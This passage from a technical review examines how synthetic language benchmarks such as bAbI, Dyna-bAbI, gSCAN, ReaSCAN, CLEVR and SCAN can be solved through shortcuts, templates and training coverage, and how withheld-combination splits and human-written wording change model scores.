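Lee and colleagues print examples from the dataset that suggest how this is possible. In one story from the second task, the football is the only object anyone touches, and all three questions ask where it is. A model can guess the question from the story. In an example of the pronoun task, two people go to the bathroom and "then they journeyed to the hallway", and the next question asks where one of them is. The answer is the last place in the story. In the motives task, the questions come right after the sentences that determine their answers. "Sumit is bored" comes just before "Where will Sumit go?", and a sentence about Sumit going to the garden comes just before a question about why he went. If bored people in the stories always go to the garden, a model can predict the answer from the last sentence alone.

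A model may be able to answer questions about size, such as whether the box fits in the chocolate, without using the sizes given in the story. If chocolates are nearly always smaller than boxes in the generator's stories, the model can learn this from the training answers.

These regularities may also explain some early scores. The LSTM of Weston and colleagues, which was given the questions, scored 50% on the first task and 72%, 74% and 94% on the three tasks with pronouns or joint subjects. The models of Kaushik and Lipton, which were given only the stories, scored 53%, 71%, 74% and 94% on the same tasks. The LSTM may therefore have made almost no use of the question, even on the last task, where it was one point short of a pass. The match is only suggestive, because the experiments used different networks.

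The comparisons are weaker evidence where the full model did poorly. On the induction task, the story-only model matched the full model, but the full model scored only 48%, and EntNet had come close to 100% two years earlier. On the third task, the full model learned so badly that it scored 39%, against 60% for the story-only model. The results for motives, pronouns and sizes are much stronger evidence because the full models did well on those tasks.

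Shortcuts like these let a model skip part of the input. High coverage is a separate fault that lets a model reuse material from its training examples. The first task has almost complete coverage of its supporting facts, yet a model without the story did no better than guessing among six rooms. In the random tables of Chang and colleagues, every input token mattered, so a partial-input baseline would have stayed close to chance even when the training set covered the whole test. Conversely, the last sentence of a motives story reveals the answer even if the rest of the story is unlike anything in training.

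The two faults also need different repairs. To remove a shortcut, a designer can ask about several objects in each story or vary the sizes of the boxes, but the training set could still cover the test after either change. A random split hides shortcuts as well as coverage, since the test stories have the same regularities as the training stories. Kaushik and Lipton recommended that every new dataset come with partial-input scores. SQuAD, a dataset of questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, did well by this measure. A strong model scored 79 out of 100 with the full input, 15 with only the paragraph and 4 with only the question.

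### Questions that combine two tasks

Tamari and colleagues built Dyna-bAbI to test models on new combinations of familiar skills. They described each bAbI task by its concept set, which consists of the events that can happen, the special forms of language and the types of question. The second task, for example, includes moving, taking and dropping, with questions about where objects are. The eleventh includes moving and pronouns, with questions about where people are. A story in which Mary goes to the kitchen and "then she picked up the milk", followed by a question about the milk, combines the two sets. This combination does not appear in the original training data, although each of its elements does.

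The researchers prepared three kinds of training set and one kind of test set. The sizes below are for a group of seven tasks.

| Dataset | Contents | Examples | Average supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| concat (training) | original data from the separate tasks | 63,000 | 1.7 |
| inject (training) | original stories with many extra questions about where people and objects are | 190,158 | 1.4 |
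| diverse (training) | new stories with a more even mixture of easy and hard questions, but some combinations withheld | 17,000 | 2.2 |
| mix (test) | new stories that can combine elements from all the tasks | 3,000 | 2.5 |

Tamari and colleagues first trained models on the concat data. On an in-distribution test of the seven tasks, every model scored between 97% and 100%. On the mix, EntNet fell to 22% and STM to 27%. RoBERTa, a language model pre-trained on large amounts of ordinary text, scored 58%. T5, also pre-trained, scored 63% in the 2021 preprint and 50% in the version published in 2022.

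EntNet and STM, the two models designed for bAbI, lost their advantage on the mix. BiDAF, a general question-answering network without pre-training, scored 31%, slightly more than either of them. On an easier mix of only two tasks, BiDAF scored 97%, EntNet 72% and STM 68%.

Some of the questions in the mix required an inference that the original questions never tested. When Jeff gives Daniel the milk, the two must be in the same room, so a reader who knows where Jeff is can work out where Daniel is. The original questions about giving cover only who gave what to whom. On questions with two supporting facts, one of them a gift, BiDAF scored 3%, T5 5% and RoBERTa 7%. It is debatable whether a network trained only on the bAbI data should be expected to make this inference. But these questions account for only part of the failure, since leaving out every question that depends on a gift would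 raise T5's published score on the mix from 50% to about 58%.

In a further experiment, T5 scored over 90% after extra training on examples like those in the mix, 500 for each type of question. The questions were therefore not too hard for it. It could learn the combinations quickly when it saw them, but training on the separate tasks had not been enough.

### More examples or more varied ones

The inject data gave T5 three times as many training examples as the original seven tasks, and T5's score on the mix rose to 72%. With the diverse data, which had less than a tenth as many examples as the inject data, T5 scored 96%. On a larger group of 12 tasks, it scored 72% with 368,831 inject examples and 85% with 24,772 diverse examples.

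Most injected questions needed only one or two supporting facts, so they gave T5 more practice at what it could already do. The diverse data contained many more questions with long chains of facts, and it also resembled the test more closely in other ways. Its stories averaged 20 sentences, as did those in the mix data, while stories in the seven-task concat data averaged 13.5. Part of the gain may therefore come from training on stories of the right length and difficulty, rather than from a better ability to combine skills. The results on the original test support this explanation. On that test's questions with three or more supporting facts, T5 scored 93% after training on inject but 78% after training on diverse, mainly because some of the original stories are much longer.

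Even with the diverse data, T5 was less accurate on questions that had more supporting facts. In the 12-task mix, it correctly answered 99% of the questions with one supporting fact, 96% of those with two and 81% of those with three or more. Accuracy was generally high when the combination of supporting facts had appeared in training, such as two moves and a pronoun. On new combinations it varied widely, and the variation grew with the number of facts. Accuracy stayed relatively high on questions about how many objects someone was carrying, or which ones. Tamari and colleagues suggest that this is because the text explicitly mentions every change of possession, so simple counting is enough.

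### "Where is Mary?" and "Is Mary in the kitchen?"

A reader who knows that Mary is in the kitchen can answer both "Is Mary in the kitchen?" and "Where is Mary?" To test whether T5 could do the same, Tamari and colleagues took 446 yes-or-no questions from the 12-task mix whose correct answer was "yes" and rewrote each as a "where" question. T5, trained on the diverse data, answered 354 of the "where" questions correctly but only 213 of the yes-or-no questions. In 145 cases, it named the right place but got the yes-or-no version wrong.

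The training data contained yes-or-no questions only in stories about people moving. In the mix, the same questions could depend on objects, gifts or pronouns. In one example, T5 correctly named a person's location but answered "maybe" to the yes-or-no version, probably because another sentence in the story said that someone was in one of two places. T5's accuracy was close to zero on certain yes-or-no questions that did depend on such "either-or" sentences. It had apparently learned separate ways of answering different types of question, instead of working out the situation once and using that to answer every question.

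There is some evidence that EntNet did build up a record of the situation. On the second task, Henaff and colleagues trained a version with a slot for each person, object and place, then checked which words each slot most resembled after a story. The slots for all four people and both objects matched their correct final locations, although the question was only about the milk. The slots for places contained nothing useful, probably because no question in that task asked who was in a room.

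EntNet could also handle stories longer than those it was trained on. In a separate task, it had to give the final positions of two agents that moved about a grid. After training on stories of up to 20 steps, it made no errors at 40 steps and had an error rate of 8% at 80. But the same design scored 22% on the seven-task mix. A network can apparently track a small world quite accurately and still be unable to use the result when a question or sentence combines things in an unfamiliar way.

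### Do the tasks pick out better models?

A benchmark can be useful without showing that a model understands anything, if methods that do well on it also do well elsewhere. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, call this property concurrence. They took 20 methods, trained and tested each one separately on each benchmark, and compared the resulting scores. One of their measures is Kendall's τ. For every pair of methods, one checks whether the two benchmarks agree about which is better. Then

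τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs.

A τ of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Liu and colleagues consider a τ above 0.8 high. If there are no ties, this means the rankings agree on more than 90% of pairs.

Between SQuAD and the other benchmarks made from questions that people wrote, τ ranged from 0.77 to 0.94. For the original bAbI tasks that Tamari and colleagues compared with SQuAD, it ranged from −0.35 to 0.03, mainly because most methods had reached the maximum score. On the second bAbI task, 16 of the 20 methods scored exactly 100%, although their SQuAD scores ranged from 65% to 89%. SpanBERT-large, the second-best model on SQuAD, was the second-worst on this bAbI task.

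The seven-task mix had a τ of 0.78 with SQuAD, which Tamari and colleagues took as a sign that tests of new combinations make better benchmarks. Much of this agreement arises because every pre-trained model beat every model without pre-training on both tests. The τ calculated from the published scores is 0.64 among the ten pre-trained models and 0.39 among the nine others with a score on the mix. The mix clearly separated pre-trained models from the rest, but was less reliable for comparing models within each group.

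Two benchmarks can rank models similarly even if one of them does not measure understanding. Liu and colleagues built an artificial benchmark with no linguistic structure or complex reasoning, and it still ranked the models without pre-training much as SQuAD did.

### What the designers had asked for

Weston and colleagues presented the tasks as prerequisites, so it would be unfair to criticise the tasks for failing to certify understanding. They also anticipated something like Dyna-bAbI, noting that later tests could build on the single-skill tasks by combining skills. They hoped researchers would keep designing new tasks to break new models, and released the simulator for this purpose. But its code generated each task with a fixed script that was hard to adjust, and for years most researchers reported scores on the same 20 tasks. Henaff and colleagues called these "a popular benchmark of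 story understanding", a larger role than the designers had given them.

The tasks have a weakness even as a list of prerequisites, because a pass is informative only if the model needs the tested skill to achieve it. Kaushik and Lipton showed that several tasks can be almost solved with either the question or the story withheld. The near-perfect scores are better evidence about learning methods. They show that EntNet and STM, unlike an LSTM, could learn the generator's regularities with only answers as supervision.

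Later language models made progress on the harder combinations, especially the larger models. In experiments by Tamari and colleagues, the larger version of each pre-trained model scored higher on the seven-task mix than the smaller one. BERT rose from 48% to 59%, RoBERTa from 58% to 64%, and ALBERT from 57% to 80%, the best result, again after training only on the original tasks. The T5 model in these experiments had 220 million parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, so its errors don't establish the limits of current systems.

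## What does templated language take out of the task?

A template fixes both the wording and the meaning of a sentence. Generators depend on this to give every question or command a known correct answer, but it also makes the language much easier than ordinary English. A generator with few words and templates repeats itself, so most test sentences also appear in the training data. Word order may carry no information, and some words may not affect the answer. Since each phrase has one fixed meaning, a model never has to recognise a paraphrase or resolve an ambiguity. The command dataset gSCAN ("grounded SCAN") has all of these weaknesses to some degree, and later researchers have tried to correct several of them.

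### A language of 675 commands

*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced gSCAN to test compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar elements correctly. An agent stands on a six-by-six grid among circles, squares and cylinders of different colours and sizes. The model receives a symbolic description of the grid and a command such as "walk to the red square cautiously". It must produce the whole sequence of actions, and one wrong action makes the answer wrong.

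Carrying out a command can take some work. An agent that walks "cautiously" looks both ways before every step. Objects of the two larger sizes are heavy, so the agent has to push them twice to move them one cell. "The small circle" may be fairly large if the only other circle is larger.

The language has only 675 possible commands. Each has one of three verbs (walk to, push or pull), one of three shapes, an optional size (small or big), an optional colour out of four, and an optional adverb out of four, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 5 combinations. Ruis and colleagues kept some for special tests, which leaves about 430 in a training set of 367,933 examples. Each command appears there with 177 different worlds on average.

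The ordinary random test uses new worlds but no new commands, so the model may have to walk to a small red circle in a different cell. A baseline model built from standard parts, including an LSTM that reads the command, scored 97.7%. It had learned to carry out familiar commands in new layouts, but the test did not measure whether it could understand new ones.

Templates can also produce many different sentences. The picture dataset CLEVR has nearly 700,000 training questions about rendered scenes of coloured objects, and some questions take up to 20 steps to answer. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, put the number of distinct step-by-step solutions, or programs, at about 450,000. Their model translates a question into a program and then runs the program on the picture. It reached 95.4% accuracy when trained with programs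 for only 18,000 questions, and 96.9% with programs for all of them. Johnson and colleagues took this as a sign that the model understood the structure of the questions. They also noted that a small number of programs might cover every program structure in CLEVR, because the questions were generated automatically. A new test question can therefore use a template the model has already seen in training.

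### Commands that survive scrambling

Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *ReaSCAN* that a gSCAN command keeps its meaning even with its words shuffled. "Square cautiously the to red walk" can only come from one command, since each word fits only one slot in the template. A model could therefore ignore word order. By contrast, commands in the original SCAN, such as "walk twice and jump thrice", lose information when shuffled.

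This criticism is based on the grammar of the commands, and Wu and colleagues did not train a model on scrambled ones. But an experiment in a different simulated world supports it. In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (2020), Hill, Mokrá and colleagues trained agents to follow commands such as "Put a mug on the tray" in a simulated 3D room. One baseline agent gave every word a fixed random vector and averaged the vectors, which discards word order. It still carried out 99% of the template commands. There were ten objects to move and only two places to put them, a bed and a tray, so "Put a tray on the mug" was never a possible command.

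It is easy to make word order matter again in templated language, and bAbI's questions about what is north of what already depended on it. ReaSCAN, which Wu and colleagues built to replace gSCAN, adds relative clauses. The target of a command may be in the same column as a blue cylinder and in the same row as a small red circle. Swapping the two colors can make the command refer to a different object.

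### Words that make no difference

gSCAN contains a test of whether a model can combine "yellow" with "square". In training, commands refer to yellow squares only as "the square", "the small square" or "the big square", while "yellow" describes other shapes. The test commands use both words together. But Wu and colleagues found that both were necessary to identify the target in only 62.7% of the test items. Colour alone was enough in 25.2%, shape alone in 10.6%, and either one in 1.4%. In a similar test with red squares, both words were necessary in 62.5%.

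These figures follow from how the generator chooses distractors. There are 12 combinations of colour and shape. For "the yellow square", the generator takes the 11 other combinations and places about half of them in the world at random. Suppose it places five. There are 462 ways to choose five combinations from 11, and 126 of them include no other yellow object, so colour alone is enough with probability 126/462, or 27%. Another 56 choices include no other square, and six choices belong to both groups. The probability that the model needs both words is therefore

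1 − (126 + 56 − 6)/462 = 62%.

By the same reasoning, a model that ignored "square" and went to a random yellow object would pick the right one about 61% of the time, so a middling score on this test is hard to interpret. The gSCAN baseline averaged 55%, but its three runs differed so much (a standard deviation of 39 points) that the average alone is not very informative. A score close to 100% is much more informative, because a model can reach it only by correctly answering nearly all of the items that require both words.

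A different rule creates a similar problem for size. When a command mentions size and colour, as in "the small red circle", the generator always adds exactly one other red circle of a different size. A model that ignores "small" but processes the rest of the command correctly therefore has a 50% chance of picking the right circle. In a test of whether models treat size as relative, the baseline scored 35% overall but 53% when the command named a colour. Ruis and colleagues concluded that it was choosing between the two circles at random.

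### Distractors that catch mistakes

A distractor can reveal a misunderstanding only if some misreading of the command leads to it. In gSCAN, most of the other objects could swap places, or change colour within limits, without affecting the correct actions. ReaSCAN's generator adds what Wu and colleagues call active distractors, which are objects a model would take as the target if it made a particular mistake. One kind differs from an object in the command by a single attribute, so a model that confuses colours, shapes or sizes would choose it. Another satisfies one clause of the command but not the other. A third fits the command if two of the objects it names swap adjectives, as with the cylinder and circle above. The generator then checks that exactly one object satisfies the whole command.

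Wu and colleagues tested two models, a simpler one adapted from the gSCAN baseline and a stronger one from Gao, Huang and Mooney (2020), *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding*. The stronger model treats the objects as points in a network and passes information between them several times, guided by the command, so that each object's representation includes its relations to the others. The table shows scores on random splits, with a separately trained model for each row.

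| Commands | Distractors | Simpler model | Graph model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relative clause | active | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| One relative clause | active | 61.3% | 97.2% |
| Two relative clauses | active | 52.8% | 96.9% |
| Two relative clauses | random | 89.8% | 98.0% |

The last two rows are the easiest to compare because the commands follow the same pattern and the training sets are about the same size (roughly 550,000 and 570,000 examples). With random distractors, the simpler model seemed to handle two-clause sentences almost perfectly, but its score was 37 points lower with active distractors. Many of the random worlds probably contained only one plausible target, so the model could find it without using both clauses.

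Some of the difference may come from training. Data with active distractors are harder to learn from, and the simpler model's three runs on them had a standard deviation of about 15 points. The same model reached 73% on these commands when it also trained on the shorter ones. The graph model lost only one point, which suggests that active distractors mainly hurt a model that had used only part of the command.

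### New combinations in gSCAN

gSCAN's special tests are withheld-combination splits, in which every element appears in training but chosen combinations of elements appear only in the test. The results improved quickly. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, trained a transformer of a kind already common for tasks that involve both pictures and text. They had not designed it specially for gSCAN.

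| What is new in the test | Baseline, 2020 | Graph model, 2020 | Transformer, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the arrangement of the world | 97.7% | 98.6% | 99.95% |
| The phrase "yellow square" | 55.0% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| A red square as the target | 23.5% | 80.3% | 99.3% |
| "Small" for a circle of size 2 | 35.0% | 87.3% | 99.0% |
| Pushing a square of size 3 | 92.5% | 99.3% | 99.98% |
| A target to the south-west | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
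| "Cautiously", after one example | 0% | not tested | 0% |
| "Pull" with "while spinning" | 22.7% | 33.6% | 22.2% |

All three models had the same training set, so it must have contained enough information for the first five tests. The networks differed in how they used that information. In the transformer, the words of the command influence how the network processes the grid, and the grid influences how it processes the words. When Qiu and colleagues removed this two-way connection, accuracy on the yellow and red squares fell to about 32%.

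Ruis and colleagues had also tried to help the baseline by adding artificial examples. Their method, GECA, finds fragments that occur in similar contexts and swaps them, much like the swaps behind k-coverage. It raised accuracy on red squares from 24% to 79%. But it lowered accuracy on the random test from 98% to 88%, because such fragments often aren't interchangeable in gSCAN. For example, "push" and "pull" occur in similar commands but require different actions.

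On the last three tests, few of the transformer's errors came from failing to find the object. After a command with "cautiously", the agent finished in the correct cell 98% of the time but did not move there in the right manner. When the target was to the south-west, it finished in the correct row or column in nearly 80% of cases, but never in both. It had learned to walk south and to walk west, but could not combine the two in one sequence.

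The transformer also needed a lot of data for such a small language. Its accuracy on most tests began to drop significantly when Qiu and colleagues trained it on less than about 40% of the data, which is around 144,000 examples, or over 300 for every distinct command. They then removed one shape, one colour and one adverb from the generator, which left about 110,000 training examples. The transformer needed more than 80% of these, or about 88,000. High accuracy on the withheld combinations therefore depended on seeing the remaining combinations very many times.

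### Harder sentences

The graph model had handled "yellow square" almost perfectly in gSCAN. Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether it would do as well when the test required both words, so they trained it on all of ReaSCAN's command patterns together, withholding some combinations.

| What is new in the test | Simpler model | Graph model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the arrangement of the world | 79.0% | 99.0% |
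| The phrase "yellow square" | 50.4% | 92.3% |
| The phrase "small cylinder" | 51.0% | 87.5% |
| Two objects never mentioned together before | 52.2% | 69.7% |
| A third relative clause | 49.7% | 57.0% |
| "Same size as" together with "inside of" | 39.4% | 52.8% |
| A red square as the target | 14.7% | 42.1% |
| A clause inside another clause | 25.7% | 22.1% |

The graph model fell from 99% to 42% on red squares, and 42% is about half its gSCAN score on the corresponding test. Wu and colleagues concluded that gSCAN scores had made such models look more capable than they were. But ReaSCAN's commands are also longer, so its distractors may not account for the whole difference.

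The 22% in the last row is less surprising. During training, a second clause always began with "and" and described the target. In the test, the second clause described the object mentioned just before it, as in "a square that is in the same row as a circle that is in the same column as a cylinder". An English speaker knows which noun the last clause describes, but a model trained only on ReaSCAN's templates has never seen such a sentence, and a rule that attaches every clause to the target would fit all of its training data. The result shows that the model did not generalise as intended, but perhaps also that the training data gave it little evidence for the intended reading.

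After their transformer had nearly solved five of gSCAN's special and ordinary tests, Qiu and colleagues used 18 templates to produce about 32,000 distinct, harder commands. A target might be "a blue square north of a red circle", with another blue square elsewhere to mislead a model that ignores the second half of the phrase. The transformer scored 95% on a random split, but only 50% when the commands referred to yellow squares as targets for the first time, and 50% when the target was south-west of the other object. No version of the model was best on every test. Removing the two-way connection between words and grid raised the south-west score to 87% but lowered the yellow-square score to 11%.

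### Why designers still use templates

Most of these faults lie in particular templates and distractor rules, so a designer can correct them without abandoning generated language. Relative clauses make word order matter, and better distractors make every word necessary. The fixed match between phrase and meaning is harder to remove because the method depends on it. ReaSCAN keeps it deliberately, with a grammar that makes clear which noun each clause modifies and a generator that rejects awkward commands such as "walk to the square that is in the same color as the red circle".

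Simple language also helps researchers find the cause of an error. When the agent failed to go south-west, they could rule out unfamiliar wording because the agent had followed the same commands in other directions thousands of times. If a person had written "head down and to the left until you hit the square", the agent could have failed because of an unfamiliar expression, the direction, or both.

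Success on such a dataset shows only that a model can connect the generator's phrases with the meanings assigned to them. To test whether the model can handle other wording, researchers have to change the wording and keep the rest of the task the same, which they have rarely managed to do.

### When the wording changes

The bAbI project includes dialogues about booking restaurant tables, as well as stories. In the easiest dialogue task, the system asks for the cuisine, place, party size and price range, then sends a query to a database. An end-to-end memory network, the design that Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced, learned this task perfectly from 1,000 dialogues. None of the exact test queries appeared in the training set, so the network had not simply memorized whole answers.

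In *Challenging Neural Dialogue Models with Natural Data*, Shalyminov, Eshghi and Lemon (2017) added hesitations to about 40% of the customers' turns, corrections to 21% and restarts to 5%. A customer might ask for a table "with indian food no sorry with spanish food". The share of correct queries fell from 100% to 28%.

In the original dialogues, the customer's request contains only one cuisine, so a network can find that word and ignore the rest of the sentence. A correction adds a second cuisine, and the network has to learn what "no sorry" means. Training on 1,000 of the untidy dialogues raised accuracy to only 53%. Accuracy was 66% with 10,000 dialogues and 80.5% with 100,000. The network did not fit its untidy training data well, so its design was part of the problem. A parser with hand-built knowledge of grammar got every query right in both versions.

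Despite the paper's title, the hesitations and corrections also came from templates. Shalyminov and colleagues inserted them automatically, which let them produce 100,000 dialogues. The result shows that a little variation was enough to lower a perfect score, but it does not measure performance on real speech.

To collect people's own wording, Johnson and colleagues asked online workers to write questions about CLEVR pictures that a smart robot would find hard to answer. They discarded any question that at least two of three other workers could not answer. The remaining questions, about 32,000, form a collection called CLEVR-Humans. The model that had answered 95.4% of the template questions correctly answered 54.0% of these correctly, and 66.6% after further training on nearly 18,000 of the human questions. A model that never saw the pictures scored 27.5% before the further training and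 36.5% after, so only part of the first model's scores reflects use of the pictures.

Wording explains only part of the 41-point drop. Some questions rephrase CLEVR's own, but others need skills that CLEVR never tests. To answer "What color is the object with a unique shape?", a model must first work out which shape occurs only once. People also used "left" and "right" differently from CLEVR's generator. The workers were also trying to write difficult questions, which ordinary users don't usually do.

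In a third experiment, reported in *ALFWorld*, Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) trained an agent called BUTLER to do household tasks using text descriptions of rooms, then tested it in a visual simulation of the same kind of rooms. With template goals such as "put a pan on the dining table", it completed 19% of tasks in familiar rooms and 10% in new ones. With goals written by people, which included 66 verbs and 189 nouns absent from the templates, it completed 8% and 3%.

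BUTLER lost more than half of its successes when people wrote the goals, but it had few to begin with. Even a version with perfect object recognition and movement completed only 37% of the template goals in familiar rooms and 26% in new ones. There were only 134 tasks in the new rooms, so the fall from 10% to 3% amounts to about nine tasks. The effect also varied by task type. Agents trained only to clean an object and put it somewhere succeeded 22% of the time in new rooms, with both template and human-written goals. Shridhar and colleagues were surprised that human-written goals worked as often as they did.

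### How much does language pretraining help?

The models that did worst in these experiments had been trained on English that came almost entirely from templates. A language model pre-trained on large amounts of ordinary text already encodes some information about which words mean similar things. Hill and colleagues tested whether an agent could use this information by passing each command through one such model, BERT, and training the rest of the agent on template commands only.

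For the test, Hill and colleagues asked people to tell somebody to put one object on another, and used the instructions as typed. The templates contained 19 different words, and the human instructions contained 180. Some of the human instructions had spelling errors ("Keep the cup in atub"), and in others the writer had mistaken one object for another. In more controlled tests, Hill and colleagues kept the template and replaced only the nouns with synonyms that people had suggested. The table gives the share of commands that each agent carried out correctly. An agent that put a random object in a random place would score 17%.

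| Agent | Templates | Synonym for the object | Synonyms for object and place | Human instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words, no pretraining | 99% | 48% | 3% | 36% |
| Word fragments and typing errors in training, no pretraining | 97% | 36% | 13% | 56% |
| BERT, averaged | 99% | 94% | 57% | 49% |
| BERT with an extra trained layer and typing errors in training | 98% | 88% | 70% | 70% |

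Pretraining helped greatly on the synonym tests. An agent that had never received the command "Put a cup on the box" could still connect it with a mug and a tray. On the human instructions, the plain BERT agent did worse than an agent without pretraining that could read word fragments and had practised on misspelled commands. The best agent combined pretraining with practice on misspellings. Much of the difficulty with people's instructions therefore came from their typing rather than their choice of words.

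The remaining drop from 98% to 70% probably has little to do with the agent. Five people new to the game carried out 69% of such instructions, because some instructions were ambiguous or wrong. In an easier task, finding and lifting a named object, the BERT agents reached up to 76% and people 75%. Hill and colleagues inferred that their best agents scored close to the maximum possible. The human figures are rough because they come from only five testers, and the instructions concerned just ten objects and two places.

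Pretraining helped much less with CLEVR-Humans. The model in *MDETR* (2021), which has a pretrained text encoder, scored 99.7% on CLEVR but 59.9% on the human questions, rising to 81.7% after extra training on them. MAC, a 2018 network without a pretrained language model, had scored 57.4% before the extra training and 81.5% after it. The two networks differ in other ways, but knowing synonyms evidently did not provide the missing skills, such as finding a unique shape.

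*CLEVRER-Humans* (2023) reports a similar result for videos of colliding objects. People described the events in their own words, using a much richer vocabulary than the original templates, and all the models did poorly. Replacing an LSTM with BERT did not necessarily help with events that were absent from training. Here too, the task changed as well as the wording, because people's judgements about what caused what differed from the original dataset's labels.

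The evidence for a nearly closed gap comes from a test that kept the same tasks and changed only the instructions. A large gap remained when people also asked for new things. BERT and the other text encoders in these experiments are far smaller than the language models of 2026, so the scores cannot show how much difficulty current systems still have with paraphrase.

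## What happens when chosen combinations are withheld from training?

A random split leaves combinations out of training by chance, and in a small world it leaves out very few. In a withheld-combination split, researchers choose which combinations to leave out, as they did with "yellow square" in gSCAN. The training set still includes every element, so an unfamiliar word or object cannot explain a failure, and the model cannot succeed simply by recalling the combination. The best-studied example is SCAN, the text-only dataset from which gSCAN takes its name.

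### A language of 102 phrases

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN to test an argument associated with the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Anyone who understands "run", "run twice" and "jump" should also understand "jump twice", but Fodor and others doubted that neural networks could do the same.

A SCAN model reads a command and writes out the sequence of actions, without a grid or picture. For "jump left", it must turn left and jump. "Opposite left" requires two left turns before the action, and "around left" requires a left turn followed by the action, repeated four times. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat a phrase. "And" joins two phrases in order, while "after" reverses them, so "walk after run" means running first. As in gSCAN, a single wrong action counts as failure.

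The grammar has only 13 words, and its commands are easy to count. Each of the verbs "walk", "look", "run" and "jump" can stand alone or take one of six endings, such as "left" or "around right", which gives 28 possibilities. "Turn" must take one of the six endings, which makes 34. Each of these can occur once, twice or thrice, so there are 102 phrases. A command is either one phrase or two phrases joined by "and" or "after":

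102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910.

The phrase "jump twice" occurs in 407 of these commands. If a researcher randomly puts 80% of all commands into the training set, it will include about 326 of those 407. A random split of this size will almost never withhold a phrase entirely.

### Training on a small share of the commands

Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs of recurrent network, which process a command word by word and then output the actions one by one. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best design scored 99.8% on the rest. They then trained the design that did best across all their experiments, an LSTM, on smaller random samples.

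| Commands in training | Share of all commands | Average appearances of each phrase | Accuracy on new commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 210 | 1% | 4 | about 5% |
| about 420 | 2% | 8 | about 54% |
| about 840 | 4% | 16 | about 93% |
| about 16,700 | 80% | 328 | 99.7% |

Even with 98% of the commands withheld, every phrase in the test set also appeared in the training set, about eight times on average. The grammar explains this figure, since 420 commands contain roughly 840 phrases and there are only 102 different ones. With 1% of the commands, Lake and Baroni found just one test phrase that was missing from training. (They measured the averages for the two smallest samples, and the other two follow from the number of phrases.)

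No test command appears in any of these training sets. *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019) accordingly describes the random split as a test that requires generalisation but involves no systematic difference between the training and test commands. The network must still join two familiar phrases in the right order, and learning to do so from 840 examples is an achievement. But the 5% score in the first row shows that including every phrase in training was not enough, as with the random tables of Chang and colleagues. The network also needed to see each phrase many times.

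### "Jump", longer sequences and "around right"

For the "jump" split, Lake and Baroni trained networks on every command without the word "jump", plus the single-word command "jump", which they repeated until it made up about 10% of the training presentations. They then tested the networks on the 7,706 longer commands that contain "jump", such as "jump twice". The training set had 13,204 different commands, over 30 times as many as the 2% sample, but lacked 20 of the 102 phrases. The best network scored 1.2%.

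The same procedure with "turn left" gave a very different result, 90.3%. The network saw the words "turn left" only as a separate command, but in training it also had to produce left turns for many other commands, such as "walk left". The jumping action, by contrast, occurred only in the sequence for "jump" itself. Even the successful network made strange mistakes. In a typical run, the design that did best overall correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

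The networks' internal vectors suggest why "jump" was so hard. On a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way, the similarity between "run" and "look" was 0.73. The closest command to "jump" was "run", at 0.15. The network had apparently not learned that "jump" was the same kind of word as "run", so it did not treat the two alike. When Lake and Baroni added some longer "jump" commands to the training set, accuracy rose to 38% with 8 commands, 78% with 16 and 88% with 32.

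In another split, the training commands required at most 22 actions and the test commands required 24 to 48. The best score was 20.8%. It rose to 60.2% when Lake and Baroni prevented the network from ending its answers too early, so premature endings were part of the problem. The split also excludes "jump around left thrice" and seven similar phrases from training, because each takes 24 actions by itself. About 80% of the test commands contain one of these eight phrases, so the low score mixes the difficulty of producing long sequences with that of interpreting new phrases.

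In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) objected that the "jump" split partly tests learning a new word from one example. They designed splits in which all the words are very familiar. In the "around right" split, the training set includes "walk right" and "walk around left" but never "around right". A learner has to work out "around right" from the way "right" works like "left" everywhere else. The table compares these splits with the earlier ones.

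| What the training set lacks | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random 20% of commands | 99.8% |
| "Turn left" in longer commands | 90.3% |
| "Jump" in longer commands | 1.2% |
| Sequences of more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| "Jump around right" | 98.4% |
| "Opposite right" after any verb | 47.6% |
| "Right" directly after any verb | 23.5% |
| "Around right" after any verb | 2.5% |

The test that withheld only "jump around right" was easy for the network, but the one that withheld "around right" with every verb was nearly impossible. In the easy test, the network had seen "walk around right", "run around right" and "look around right", and only had to put a different verb in a familiar pattern. This resembles the swaps behind k-coverage, except that a new verb also changes the answer. In the hard test, a learner that had worked out what "around" and "right" mean would not have needed to see them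 together. Loula and colleagues found that training on the pattern with a single verb was almost enough for success with "jump", but it took 64 of these commands to reach about 70% accuracy, and accuracy peaked at 512 commands.

Withholding a combination is therefore not enough to make a test demanding. The result depends heavily on how similar the closest combinations left in training are to the withheld one, so reporting only the 98.4% could easily mislead readers.

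### New colours and new questions in CLEVR

In *CLEVR*, Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) tested the same idea with pictures. The dataset has a version for this, the Compositional Generalization Test (CoGenT). In its training pictures, every cube is grey, blue, brown or yellow, and every cylinder is red, green, purple or cyan. The test pictures swap the two sets of colours. Spheres can be any of the eight colours in both the training and test pictures.

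The strongest model tested correctly answered 85% of questions about the colour of cubes and cylinders when the colours matched those in training, but only 51% after the swap. It did about equally well in both conditions on questions about the colour of spheres. Its accuracy on the material of cubes and cylinders fell less, from 90% to 81%, and the other models' accuracy on material did not drop.

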